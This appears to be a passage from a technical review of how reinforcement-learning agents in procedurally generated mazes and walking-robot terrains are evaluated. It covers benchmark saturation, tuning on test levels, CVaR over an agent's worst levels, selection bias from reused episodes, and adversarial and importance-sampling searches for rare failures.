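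Designers can misjudge which mazes an agent will find hard because they see the whole maze from above, while the agent sees a few cells at a time and has habits from training that they don't know about. Automated searches have found simple-looking mazes that defeat strong agents. Designers are probably better than random choice at finding failures they can imagine, such as an agent getting lost in a spiral. But worst-case robustness is supposed to rule out unforeseen failures, and there is no reason to expect hand-drawn levels to reveal those more often than random levels do.

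### When the methods tie

A level helps to compare training methods only if some methods solve it more often than others. Scores saturate when every method solves most of the levels in a test nearly always or nearly never. If the weaker of two methods averages 0.98 on a test, for example, the stronger one can lead by at most 0.02.

Part of the maze suite has already reached that point. Mead and colleagues report that DR and SFL both scored at least 0.99 on three of the eight mazes, so the comparison between them depends on the other five. Rutherford and colleagues found that most methods performed similarly on their hand-designed mazes. Monette and colleagues left single-agent JaxNav out of their experiments because they considered its results "highly saturated".

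Randomly sampled levels can also be so easy that methods are hard to tell apart. In tests by Rutherford and colleagues, all the methods solved the vast majority of 10,000 random mazes, so their averages were all close to 100%. The researchers plotted the solve rates on a logarithmic scale. When they repeated the tests on easier mazes, with at most 30 walls instead of 60, all the methods performed very similarly, even on the mazes where each did worst.

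A test that is too hard has the same effect. Gilewicz and colleagues describe each terrain by eight numbers for features such as slopes, stairs and gaps, and can make it easier by shrinking them towards flat ground. At a quarter of full difficulty, DR's agents solved 84.5 per cent of random levels on W01-TEK but only 14.9 per cent on Spot, the Boston Dynamics robot. All 14 methods scored between 14.1 and 17.9 per cent on Spot. Scores were lower still at full difficulty, and the leading method on Spot was among those that did not exceed 5 per cent.

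Saturation therefore comes from the difficulty of the levels, not from drawing them by hand. But a hand-designed suite is harder to repair. Gilewicz and colleagues could change one setting and keep the same 2,048 terrains in milder form, and anyone with a large sample of levels can use only the hardest ones. Repairing a hand-designed suite means replacing levels, and new scores are then no longer comparable with old ones.

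Methods can also tie because the results are too noisy to separate them. When Coward and colleagues ran DR, PLR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL on the maze suite, all four scored between 0.66 and 0.72, well below the ceiling. The standard deviations between training runs were 0.05 to 0.09, so with ten runs the difference between PLR and PLR⊥ has a standard error of about 0.04. A true gap of 0.06 could easily go unnoticed, so the tie does not show that the methods are equally good.

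### Tuning on the test

Researchers usually choose a training method's settings, such as the learning rate or the number of levels to store for replay, by trying several values and keeping the ones that perform best on some validation levels. If the final test includes those levels, it is no longer entirely new to the method, because the researchers have selected settings that suit them, even though the agent never trains on them.

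Later papers kept the 2021 practice of tuning on SixteenRooms, Labyrinth and Maze. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* selects its maze settings on these three levels, citing the 2021 protocol. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* also uses them to select settings, with three training runs per setting, and then includes all three among the 12 mazes in its final results. For car racing, it tunes on the German, Italian and Singaporean circuits and then includes them in the 20-circuit test.

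A small validation set makes the problem worse. For mazes, the paper lists four entropy-bonus values for the agents and four for the teacher, which makes 16 combinations. If all 16 were equally good on average, and success rates again varied between levels with a standard deviation of 0.3, the best-looking combination on three random levels would exceed its true average by up to about 0.3 because it happened to suit those levels. On 10,000 levels the excess would be at most 0.005. Training again with new random seeds doesn't remove this error, since a combination that suits a spiral will still suit it in the next run. The three validation levels make up a quarter of the average in a final test of 12 mazes, so an excess of 0.3 on them would raise the overall score by nearly 0.08. The highest and lowest scores of DR, PLR, PLR⊥ and ACCEL differ by only 0.06 in Coward and colleagues' results.

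These are upper limits, because settings tend to do well or badly on the same levels. The published results show no clear sign of such inflation. PLR⊥ averaged 0.64 on the three tuning mazes and 0.63 on the other nine. PAIRED with an entropy bonus and one-way cloning averaged 0.61 on the tuning mazes and 0.58 on the others, while PAIRED with the entropy bonus alone averaged 0.36 and 0.48. This is a weak check because the mazes differ in difficulty and four of the nine are close relatives of the tuning levels. The overlap is a flaw in the method, but nobody has shown that it changed a conclusion.

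Tuning in one paper can also affect the results of later ones. Coward and colleagues chose settings similar to those in the *minimax* library, and Monette and colleagues largely reused the settings of two earlier papers, one of them by Rutherford and colleagues. Reused settings still reflect how they were originally selected, even if the later paper never tunes on the test levels. Rutherford and colleagues report using 60 training runs to tune SFL for JaxNav, 90 for PLR and 270 for ACCEL. They don't name the levels on which they compared those runs, so readers can't check whether any were also test levels.

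Even if everyone tuned on separate levels, the field would gradually adapt to a fixed public test, because researchers are more likely to publish and build on methods that score well on it. A published list of 10,000 random levels would eventually have this problem too, but anyone can run the generator with a new seed and test the same agents again. The new levels come from the same distribution, so if scores fall by much more than the sampling error, the methods have adapted to the old list. A designer can also draw ten new mazes, but if scores fall on those, nobody can tell whether the methods had adapted to the old mazes or the new ones are harder.

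Structured test families allow the same check while still letting people choose what to test. Gilewicz and colleagues chose seven kinds of terrain for a walking robot, including stairs, slopes and trenches, none of which any method trains on. They generated 64 levels for each kind at each of four strengths, 1,792 in all. A program can generate new levels of the same kinds when the old ones have been used too often.

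## Measuring the worst share of a large random sample

A large random sample gives a mean success rate with a known margin of error, but very different agents can have the same high mean. Suppose one agent succeeds in 98 per cent of its attempts on every level, while another always fails on one level in fifty and always succeeds on the rest. Both have a mean of 0.98, but on their worst 5 per cent of levels the first scores 0.98 and the second 0.60. Rutherford and colleagues proposed reporting this mean over the worst levels, called CVaR, as a better measure of robustness than an average over hand-designed levels.

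### How the protocol works

The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 levels at random, keeping only solvable ones.
2. Run a trained agent for ten episodes on each level and record the fraction it solves.
3. Pick the α per cent of levels with the lowest fractions. For α = 1, these are the worst 100 levels.
4. Run the agent again on the levels picked, and average its success rate over the new episodes only.
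5. Do the same for every agent trained with the same method from a different random seed, and report the mean and standard error over these training runs.
6. Repeat from step 3 for other values of α, and plot the score against α.

Rutherford and colleagues trained ten agents per method on the maze and single-robot JaxNav, and five per method on XLand-Minigrid and multi-robot JaxNav. Monette and colleagues later used the protocol on the maze, XLand-Minigrid and Craftax, with ten agents per method.

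To write CVaR as a formula, treat α as a fraction and let q(u) be the success rate that marks off the worst share u of solvable levels. Then

CVaR_α = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du.

For a sample of N levels, sort the success rates in ascending order, r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ r_N, and let k be αN rounded up to a whole number. The estimate is the average of the lowest k:

CVaR_α ≈ (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/k.

At α = 100 per cent the average covers every level, so CVaR is the mean success rate. When k = 1, it is the lowest success rate in the sample. *RCSP* (2026), which uses CVaR to choose a robot's movements among uncertain obstacles, avoids using the single worst case because one extreme or noisy sample would then determine the score. Noise has the same effect in a test of levels. If each level is tested for ten episodes, an agent that solves every level half the time will fail all ten on a given level with probability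 1/1,024. Among 10,000 levels, it will fail every episode on about ten, so the lowest recorded success rate will be 0, although the true minimum is 0.5.

The meaning of α in CVaR scores varies between papers. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses α = 0.9 for the worst 10 per cent, which other papers would write as α = 0.1. It also takes the worst share of episodes, whereas Rutherford and colleagues take the worst share of levels. The worst episodes are not informative when each episode either succeeds or fails. An agent that solves every level 70 per cent of the time fails in 30 per cent of its episodes, so its worst 10 per cent of episodes are all failures and score 0. Averaging the episodes on each level before selecting the worst levels gives 0.7, which correctly reflects that the agent has no especially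 weak levels.

Comparing points on a curve over several values of α reveals more than reading each point alone. If an agent averages 0.2 on its worst 5 per cent of levels and 0.5 on its worst 10 per cent, its average on the levels between the 5 and 10 per cent marks must be (0.10 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.2)/0.05 = 0.8. This agent does very badly on a small group of levels and fairly well outside it.

However, CVaR gives no information beyond the mean if agents solve each level either always or never. An agent that fails on a share f of levels then has a mean of 1 − f and a CVaR of 1 − f/α, or 0 if f is larger than α. Agents that fail on 2 and 3 per cent of levels differ by one point in the mean and by 20 points in CVaR when α is 5 per cent. The larger gap is easier to see on a plot, but differences between training runs also grow by a factor of 20, so a statistical test is no more likely to tell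 the methods apart. CVaR is most useful when agents with similar means spread their failures differently across levels, like the two agents in the earlier example that both succeed in 98 per cent of attempts.

### Agents with different worst levels

Step 3 uses the agent's own results, so each agent is scored on a different set of levels. Its CVaR is its lowest average success rate on any k levels in the sample. Rutherford and colleagues call the procedure adversarial because it works as if an opponent who knew the agent's success rates had chosen which k levels to count. No designer picking k levels from the same sample could produce a lower true average.

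An agent that does at least as well as another on every level will have at least as high a CVaR at every α, but the reverse does not hold. In the earlier example with four levels, agent B scored 0.58 on its worst tenth and agent A scored 0.24, yet A was better on three of the four levels. A higher CVaR means that an agent's own worst results are less severe, but the agent may still do poorly on the levels where its rival fails.

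Rutherford and colleagues therefore also use the same sample to report the mean success rate over all 10,000 levels and to draw a heat map that compares two methods level by level. For each level, they average each method's solve rate over its training runs. The cell at (x, y) shows how many levels method A solves x per cent of the time and method B solves y per cent of the time. Both methods solve levels on the diagonal equally often, and A solves levels below it more often. In JaxNav, many levels lay in the corner where both methods nearly always succeed, and the differences between the methods came from the rest.

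In their tests of four-legged robots, Gilewicz and colleagues compare each pair of methods, A and B, by reporting the share of levels on which A's solve rate is higher than, lower than or equal to B's, and the mean difference with a confidence interval. Both measures are needed. If A leads by 0.1 on 30 per cent of levels, trails by 0.3 on another 10 per cent and ties on the rest, A is ahead on three times as many levels as B, but their mean solve rates are equal.

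Some levels will appear to favour one method purely by chance. Gilewicz and colleagues pool eight episodes from each of five training runs, which gives 40 episodes per level and method. They then calculate the average gap that episode noise alone would produce, and compare the observed gap with it. For example, if two identical policies both solved a level half the time, their measured rates would still differ by about 0.09 on average. An observed gap no larger than the one expected from noise gives no evidence that the methods differ on particular levels. A larger gap is harder to interpret because the calculation leaves out luck in training, so two batches of agents trained by the same method could also produce one.

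Pooling runs can also hide weaknesses. Suppose a method produces ten agents, each of which always fails on a different tenth of the levels and solves the rest. Their pooled solve rate is 90 per cent on every level, so the heat map shows no weak spot, yet each agent scores 0 on its worst 10 per cent. The CVaR protocol reveals this because it ranks the levels separately for each agent. This also matches practice better, since people usually deploy one agent.

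### Scoring levels on the episodes that selected them

The second set of episodes in step 4 is there to avoid selection bias. Suppose an agent solves every level exactly half the time, and the tester runs four episodes on each. The true score on any quarter of the levels is 0.5, but the measured results vary by chance:

| Successes in four episodes | Measured success rate | Share of levels |
| --- | --- | --- |
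| 0 | 0.00 | 6.25 per cent |
| 1 | 0.25 | 25 per cent |
| 2 | 0.50 | 37.5 per cent |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25 per cent |
| 4 | 1.00 | 6.25 per cent |

The apparent worst quarter consists of all the levels with no successes, which make up 6.25 per cent of the sample, and enough levels with one success to supply the other 18.75 per cent. Scoring them on the same four episodes gives

(6.25 × 0 + 18.75 × 0.25)/25 = 0.1875,

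or about 0.19. The agent appears to have a serious weakness on a quarter of the levels, though all the levels are equally hard for it. The tester has picked the levels where it was unlucky and then counted the bad luck as part of the score.

Running more episodes reduces this error slowly. When all levels are equally hard, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes per level, so four times as many episodes only halve it. The score would still be about 0.34 with 16 episodes per level and about 0.44 with 100.

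Scoring the worst quarter on new episodes solves the problem with much less compute. The bad luck that put a level in the worst quarter doesn't affect its new episodes, so in this example they average 0.5. Gilewicz and colleagues get the same benefit without a separate round of testing by using cross-fitting. They run every level in two independent passes of four episodes, then rank the levels on one pass and score the worst quarter on the other, so the episodes used for scoring are separate from those used for selection. They then swap the passes and average the two results.

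They checked both estimates in a simulation of 2,000 levels with a true success rate of 0.5 and four episodes per pass. Ranking and scoring on the same pass gave 0.19, as the calculation above predicts, and cross-fitting gave 0.49. The remaining difference from 0.5 is about what random variation would produce in a simulation of that size.

Cross-fitting and a separate second round use the same number of episodes in different ways. With eight episodes per level, cross-fitting splits them into two sets of four, ranks the levels on each set and scores the worst quarter on the other. A tester could instead rank the levels on seven episodes each, then run four new episodes on each level in the worst quarter, which also averages eight per level (7 + 4/4 = 8). This ranks the levels more accurately but halves the number of episodes behind the final score. The better choice depends on whether ranking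 errors or noise in the score is the larger problem.

### Errors in the ranking

Running new episodes on the chosen levels doesn't correct errors in which levels were chosen. Suppose a tester ranks levels on a single episode each, and the agent succeeds 40 per cent of the time on half the levels and 80 per cent on the other half. Its true score on its worst quarter of levels is 40 per cent.

The agent fails that episode on 60 per cent of the hard levels and 20 per cent of the easy ones. Overall, it fails on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40 per cent of levels, which is more than the quarter the tester needs. The apparent worst quarter is thus an arbitrary selection of failed levels, and scoring it on the same episodes gives 0. Three-quarters of the failed levels are hard and one-quarter are easy, so new episodes give

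0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.5.

This is too high by 0.1, because easy levels on which the agent was unlucky have taken the place of hard ones. New episodes have removed the bias that made the score too low, but have left one that makes it too high. Ranking on more episodes reduces both errors:

| Ranking episodes per level | Scored on the same episodes | Scored on new episodes | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
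| 1 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With ten ranking episodes, as Rutherford and colleagues use, scoring on new episodes gives almost exactly the right answer here, while reusing the ranking episodes still gives an answer that is far off. Ten episodes would separate the levels less well if their success rates were closer together, but confusing such levels would also cause a smaller error in the score.

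The two scoring methods err in opposite directions on average, whatever the sample. For a given sample, the true CVaR is the lowest true average over any k levels, so if the ranking picks a different k levels, their true average can only be the same or higher. New episodes estimate that average without bias, so any bias in the resulting CVaR estimate is upward. Scoring on the same episodes used for ranking takes the lowest of many noisy averages, which on average is lower than the lowest true one. Reporting both figures gives readers a rough lower and upper limit for the true value, and a wide gap between them suggests that the ranking needs more episodes.

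Statisticians have studied the same problem in finance, where an outer simulation draws market scenarios and an inner one estimates the loss in each. Levels correspond to scenarios and episodes to inner samples. *Nested Multilevel Monte Carlo with Preintegration for Efficient Risk Estimation* (2026) gives a theorem for the closely related task of estimating how often the average in a scenario exceeds a threshold. The leading part of the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of inner samples. By that rule, ten times as many episodes per level would remove about nine-tenths of the bias. The error can shrink more slowly when many levels have the same success rate. In the example where every level has a success rate of 0.5, the error from reusing episodes shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m.

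### When the worst quarter scores as well as the average

Gilewicz and colleagues found that agents trained with DR for the robot W01-TEK solved 84.5 per cent of random levels at a quarter of full difficulty, and 84.6 per cent on the worst quarter of those levels. Seven of the 14 methods scored slightly higher on their worst quarter than on average. A true CVaR cannot exceed the mean, but an estimate can if the ranking of levels contains little information.

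The levels may be about equally hard for these agents. On flat ground, the same agents succeeded in 87.3 per cent of episodes, so they failed nearly as often with no terrain as with mild terrain. Each episode has its own random walking command, and a robot told to turn sharply can end up too close to its starting point to count as successful, whatever the ground is like. If most failures come from the commands, no quarter of the terrains is much worse than the others.

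The other possibility is that some levels are harder, but four episodes are too few to identify them. At a success rate of 0.85, an agent fails at least one of four episodes on nearly half the levels by chance. By a rough calculation, if true success rates varied between levels with a standard deviation of 0.03, the true worst-quarter score would be about 4 points below the mean, but ranking levels on four episodes each would reveal less than one point of that gap. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the true gap would be about 6 points and the measured one nearly 2. Random error in these figures, averaged over five training runs, is about a quarter of a point. The results therefore make a large spread unlikely, but do not rule out a real gap of a few points.

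They also make it unlikely that there were many levels the agent always failed. Such a level would rank near the bottom in both passes, so noise would be unlikely to keep it out of the worst quarter. If 1 per cent of the levels were like this, they would make up 4 per cent of the worst quarter and lower its score by more than 3 points.

At full difficulty the same procedure does show a difference, with DR's agents solving 36.0 per cent of those levels on average and 16.0 per cent in the worst quarter. Four ranking episodes are evidently enough to reveal a gap when some terrains are much harder than others. If the worst-quarter score is close to the mean, a tester should rank the levels on more episodes before concluding that the agent has no weak spots.

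### Which levels count as solvable

Unsolvable levels would distort the measure if they stayed in the sample. If 5 per cent of levels had no solution, every agent would score 0 on its worst 5 per cent, and no agent could score more than 0.5 on its worst 10 per cent. Rutherford and colleagues found a similar problem in training. A method that trained agents on the levels they failed most often did well when all the levels were solvable, but badly when some were not, because it favoured the unsolvable ones.

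For the maze, a program can check whether a path leads from the start to the goal, and the tester can remove levels that have none. Levels with many walls are more likely to have a blocked goal, so the filtered sample contains a smaller share of dense mazes than the generator produces. The score covers only the generator's solvable levels, and readers need to know that the tester removed the rest.

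A path is also weaker evidence that a level can be solved when several robots share a map. In JaxNav with four robots, Rutherford and colleagues check each robot's path separately. Two robots may each have a clear route but meet head-on in a corridor one cell across. The corridor is 1 metre wide and each robot is 0.5 metres wide, so they could pass only with no clearance. Some levels that pass the check may therefore be impossible for the group, and these would lower every method's score on its worst levels.

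No comparable check exists for walking robots, because nobody can tell from a terrain's shape whether some policy could cross it. Gilewicz and colleagues instead count a level as solvable for a given robot if at least one training run of any method succeeds in at least one episode of one pass. With 14 methods and five runs each, a level gets 280 attempts. They then score the agents on the other pass, so that a lucky success can't both qualify a level as solvable and raise the score on it.

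Under this definition, an agent's score depends on which other agents are in the study. Suppose the existing agents together succeed on 50 of 100 levels, and one agent always solves 10 of those 50. Its score on the solvable levels is 20 per cent. If someone adds a better agent that succeeds on 30 more levels, the solvable set grows to 80 and the old agent's score falls to 12.5 per cent, although its behaviour has not changed. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore say readers should compare these scores only within one robot. The same caution applies to comparisons with a later study that tests other agents.

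The filter makes little difference for some robots and a large difference for others. At full difficulty, DR's mean on W01-TEK rises only from 36.0 to 36.9 per cent when the filter removes unsolvable levels. On the Unitree Go2, ACCEL's mean rises from 4.4 to 8.6 per cent, which implies that the filter removes about half the levels. Some of those levels may be physically impossible, but others may just be too hard for current methods, and a test of generalisation ought to keep them.

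Gilewicz and colleagues apply this filter to the mean but not to CVaR, and the Go2 results include a real example of ranking errors. On about half the levels, no agent succeeded in 280 attempts, so the true score on ACCEL's worst quarter must be very close to 0, but the cross-fitted estimate is 2.1 per cent. With an average success rate of 4.4 per cent, ACCEL's agents fail all four ranking episodes on more than 80 per cent of levels, so the ranking can't separate levels they never solve from levels they solve occasionally. The error is small in absolute terms, but it makes the estimate nearly half the mean.

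Graded rewards make the worst levels harder to identify. In the maze, a low success rate on a solvable level always means that the agent could do better. Craftax has no single goal, so its levels produce scores instead of successes and failures, and some levels may offer less reward than others. Ranking by return would then place low-reward levels among the worst even if the agent played them perfectly. Ranking by regret would avoid this, but testers generally can't calculate regret for Craftax.

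### Choosing α and dividing the episodes

A small α focuses the score on the most serious failures but leaves fewer levels to measure them with. With 10,000 levels, the worst 10 per cent contains 1,000 levels, the worst 1 per cent contains 100 and the worst 0.1 per cent contains only ten. If success rates within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error from sampling levels alone is about 0.01, 0.03 and 0.09 respectively. Random variation between episodes and mistakes in ranking the levels add to this error.

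A very small α can also make different agents look the same. Agents that always fail on 2 per cent and 5 per cent of levels both score 0 on their worst 1 per cent, but at α = 10 they score 0.8 and 0.5. If α is large, though, a few levels that the agent always fails hardly affect the score. Gilewicz and colleagues report only the worst 25 per cent, which is reasonable for 2,048 levels and four ranking episodes but is a weak test for rare failures.

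Plotting the whole curve, as Rutherford and colleagues do, avoids having to choose a single α. In JaxNav with one robot, all methods performed similarly at α = 100 but differed at lower values, which the mean alone would not have shown. Researchers who report results at only one α should choose it before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the one at which their own method looks best.

The tester also has to divide a fixed number of episodes between more levels and more attempts per level. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) cites a standard result for nested simulations. With Γ samples in total, the number of scenarios (here, levels) should grow as Γ^(2/3) and the number of inner samples (episodes per level) as Γ^(1/3). With n levels and m episodes on each, the squared random error is roughly a/n and the squared bias roughly b/m², where a and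 b are constants. Minimising their sum while keeping nm = Γ gives these growth rates.

The ranking stage of the protocol uses 100,000 episodes, ten on each of 10,000 levels. If the unknown constants were both about 1, the rule would give about 1,710 levels with 58 episodes each. This suggests that a tester with more computing time should not use all of it on extra levels. It does not show that the protocol divides its episodes badly, because the constants could be quite different, and scoring on new episodes already removes much of the bias that the rule is meant to control.

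Ranking the levels in two stages is an improvement that takes fewer episodes. The tester could run a few episodes on every level, discard the levels that the agent clearly solves, and use the remaining ranking episodes on the others. The final score would still need new episodes, because those from the second stage would also have affected which levels counted as the worst.

The second round of episodes adds little computation when α is small. If it also has ten episodes per level, scoring the worst 10 per cent adds 10,000 episodes to the original 100,000, while a curve that extends to α = 100 adds 100,000. Even that is practical in a fast simulator. Rutherford and colleagues found that running 25,000 mazes in parallel takes about as long as running a few hundred, and testing doesn't require the time-consuming step of updating the agent. Their training method, SFL, runs its policy on thousands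 of random mazes to find suitable ones, which took 2.2 seconds of an iteration lasting about 38 seconds. Training a maze agent took about 28 minutes.

The test also takes little computation for simulated walking robots. Testing one W01-TEK agent on 2,048 levels with eight episodes each takes at most 4.9 million simulation steps, less than 2 per cent of the 300 million used to train it. The protocol is not feasible with a physical robot, because 100,000 six-second episodes would take almost seven days of continuous walking and someone would have to build 10,000 terrains.

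No choice of α or m helps with failures too rare to appear in the sample at all.

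## Searching for the levels on which an agent fails

Even a perfect score on 10,000 random levels is consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size has about a 90% chance of containing no failures (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A short hand-designed list will include a level that causes such a rare failure only if a designer happens to think of it. Some researchers therefore use adversarial search, which optimises over levels to find ones where a trained agent fails.

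Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that showing a failure rate is below ε takes at least 1/ε random episodes. Showing it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3/ε episodes without a failure. Their example is a self-driving car company for which one crash outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would have to test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles to find out whether it was worth selling.

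Sampling is more practical for mazes than this example suggests. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 episodes, or at most 75 million steps, which the fastest maze simulator can run in about 40 seconds. Sampling becomes impractical when the simulator is slow or the agent is a real robot. Even a fast simulator doesn't help with levels that the generator almost never produces, such as long spirals.

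Searching for levels on which an agent fails is useful only if failures are concentrated on particular levels. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 could mean that the agent always fails on one level in 100,000, or that it fails once in 100,000 attempts on every level. In the second case, searching would not help because no level is worse than any other.

### Simple mazes that defeat strong agents

In 2018 and 2019, researchers at DeepMind developed two ways to search for levels on which an agent fails. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes one as a derivative-free optimisation that directly minimises the agent's expected reward. "Derivative-free" means the optimiser uses only the scores the agent gets on the levels tried so far. This suits mazes, where a wall is either present or absent and can't change by a tiny amount.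 A basic search like this runs the agent several times on each of a batch of mazes, keeps the mazes with the lowest average reward, changes a few walls in each and repeats.

In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues optimised the structure of procedurally generated 3D mazes to make agents with a first-person view perform badly. The agents matched human performance on average, but the search found mazes, some of them surprisingly simple, where the agents failed to reach the goal.

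Kohli and colleagues report that random samples almost never contained a maze with a high failure probability. They also found that the mazes from the search kept their high failure probabilities after the researchers removed many of the walls. Removing a wall can't block a route or make the shortest one longer, so a long or complicated route can't be the whole explanation. The agent may instead have failed because the simplified mazes were unfamiliar. A person would find sparse mazes easy, but an agent gets little practice in them if its generator usually produces mazes full of walls.

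Other agents also failed on these levels, including some with significantly different neural network architectures. The cause is therefore more likely to be something the agents had in common, such as the distribution of levels they trained on, than a quirk of a single network.

These results show that an agent can match people on average and still fail badly on an easy maze. They don't show how much such failures matter in practice, because finding one such maze by searching for it gives no estimate of how often the agent will encounter others.

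### Learning from agents that fail more often

Searching becomes harder as the agent improves. If it succeeds on nearly every level the search tries, nearly every level gets the same perfect score, and the optimiser has no indication of which changes make a level worse. Uesato and colleagues got round this by using earlier versions of the same agent, which fail more often and whose results are already in the training records. Their method has four steps:

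1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, whether the agent failed, how far training had progressed and how much random noise was added to the agent's actions.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure, leaving out the start of training, when the agent fails very often.
3. Draw many starting conditions at random and pick the one with the highest predicted probability of failure.
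4. Run the final agent on it, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the agent fails.

The predictor has to rank levels well by how likely the agent is to fail on them, but its probabilities don't have to be accurate. For example, if the final agent fails a thousandth as often as an earlier version on every level, both have the same worst levels.

Uesato and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the driving task, 12 numbers describe the shape of a race track, and the agent fails if it hits a wall. In the humanoid task, a simulated body has to stay standing from a random starting pose, which serves as the level, and the agent fails if the body's head drops below 0.7 metres. The table gives results for the median of five agents on each task.

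| | Driving | Humanoid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected episodes to find a failure at random | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Expected episodes with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Expected time at random | 2.7 hours | 77 hours |
| Expected time with the predictor | 1.1 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Time to train the predictor | 5 minutes | 70 minutes |

Training the humanoid agent took fewer than 300,000 episodes. Random testing would need more episodes than that to have a 95 per cent chance of finding even one failure, so a tester could run as many test episodes as training took and still conclude that the agent never falls.

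A method that takes less work is to rerun the final agent on the starting conditions where it failed during training, most recent first. On the humanoid task, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a failure, and it found none for one of the five agents. An agent can learn to handle the cases it practised and still have the underlying weakness. PLR and ACCEL train repeatedly on stored hard levels. Using those levels as tests would probably have the same problem, because they are the ones the agent has practised most.

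The predictor depends on a similar assumption, that the final agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures. This held well enough in both tasks. It might not hold in a maze, where an agent fails early in training because it bumps into walls, but later might fail only by circling endlessly around one kind of loop.

### From found failures to a failure rate

The number of episodes a search needs is a poor measure of how common failures are. In random tests by Uesato and colleagues, driving agents failed about 110 times as often as humanoid agents, but searching with the predictor found a failure only about seven times as quickly in driving as in the humanoid task.

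Importance sampling can recover the true rate. The tester deliberately draws more of the levels that are likely to cause failures, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. Write g(θ) for the probability that the generator draws level θ, and s(θ) for the probability under the tester's own distribution, known as the proposal. The tester draws n levels from the proposal and runs one episode on each, recording cᵢ = 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The estimate is

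failure rate ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ w(θᵢ) cᵢ, where w(θ) = g(θ)/s(θ).

It is correct on average because the proposal cancels out. With 1 − p(θ) as the probability of failing on level θ,

Σ s(θ) × [g(θ)/s(θ)] × [1 − p(θ)] = Σ g(θ) [1 − p(θ)],

which is the failure rate under the generator.

Suppose an agent fails in 1 episode in 100,000 on the generator's levels, and the proposal raises this to 1 in 10. If the proposal makes every failure level 10,000 times as likely as the generator does, each failure has a weight of 1/10,000. In 1,000 runs the tester sees about 100 failures, and the estimate is

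100 × (1/10,000)/1,000 = 1/100,000.

The standard error is about 9 per cent of the estimate. Random sampling would need about 11 million episodes to reach the same precision, and 1,000 random episodes would have only a 1 per cent chance of including a failure.

The method needs a stated distribution over levels, so a tester can't use it to turn results on a hand-drawn list into a failure rate. The tester doesn't need a formula for g(θ), though. Uesato and colleagues draw a level from the generator and accept it with a probability that depends on the predicted risk, f(θ). If that probability is √f(θ), the level's weight is the average of √f over the generator's levels, divided by √f(θ). They can estimate that average by drawing many levels without running the agent on any of them, which takes very little compute for a maze generator.

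Taking the square root minimises the random error of the estimate. A tester who only wanted to find one failure as quickly as possible would run the agent repeatedly on the level where it is most likely to fail, but estimating a failure rate also requires sampling levels with moderate risk, because there may be many of them. Under the square-root rule, a level that causes failure 1 per cent of the time is a tenth as likely to be accepted as a level that always does, whereas a proportional rule would make it a hundredth as likely.

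The proposal must also cover all the ways in which the agent fails. Suppose half of the failures in the example come from spirals and half from a rare kind of crossroads. The proposal draws spirals often but draws these crossroads only once in a million levels, even less often than the generator does. If each test has 1,000 runs, then in 999 out of 1,000 tests the tester sees no crossroads failure and reports about half the true rate. In the remaining test, a single crossroads failure has a weight of 5 and raises the estimate to about 500 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but a tester normally runs only one and could not detect the problem from its results.

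Coverage explains why the predictor helped less with estimating failure rates than with finding failures. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid, to get within a factor of three of the true failure rate with 95 per cent probability. For the humanoid, that is a 34-fold reduction, compared with about 3,100-fold for finding a single failure.

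Their humanoid predictor gives higher failure probabilities to poses unlike any in its training data, which reduces the risk that the tester neglects unfamiliar cases. They also suggest running a random test alongside the guided one and using the random test's estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing and protects against a bad predictor when failures are fairly common, but not when they are too rare for the random test to find.

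Better estimates also help in choosing between agents. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 never failed, so those results gave no basis for choosing among them. The version chosen with the guided test was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen with random testing. Reliability did not rise steadily during training, so simply taking the last version would not have been safe.

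### Trained adversaries and other recent searches

An adversary can itself be a learning agent. In a 2020 interview on the podcast AXRP, the AI researcher Adam Gleave described training an adversary that shared an environment with a "victim" agent. The adversary could take only the same actions as the victim and could not add noise to the victim's sensors, yet it made the victim fail in surprising ways. A tester could use this approach in an environment such as multi-robot JaxNav, where the other robots' behaviour affects how hard a level is.

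More recent work uses trained adversaries mainly to improve agents. *UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training an adversary to minimise the return of a fixed agent and training the agent to cope with a fixed adversary. Training is unstable because each side has to adapt to an opponent that keeps changing. A tester can use the first stage alone and keep the agent frozen throughout. This gives the adversary a fixed target, although it may still need a great many episodes to learn to exploit it.

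Language models can also propose levels. In *COvolve* (2026), a language model produces several modified versions of the current environment, and the method keeps the one on which a mixture of the policies trained so far has the lowest expected return. The environments include Minigrid mazes with keys and locked doors. A language model could plausibly propose a change, such as putting a key behind the wrong door, that random edits would take a long time to produce. As tests, however, these levels would have the same weakness as hand-designed ones, because the model would tend towards difficulties that people have already written about.

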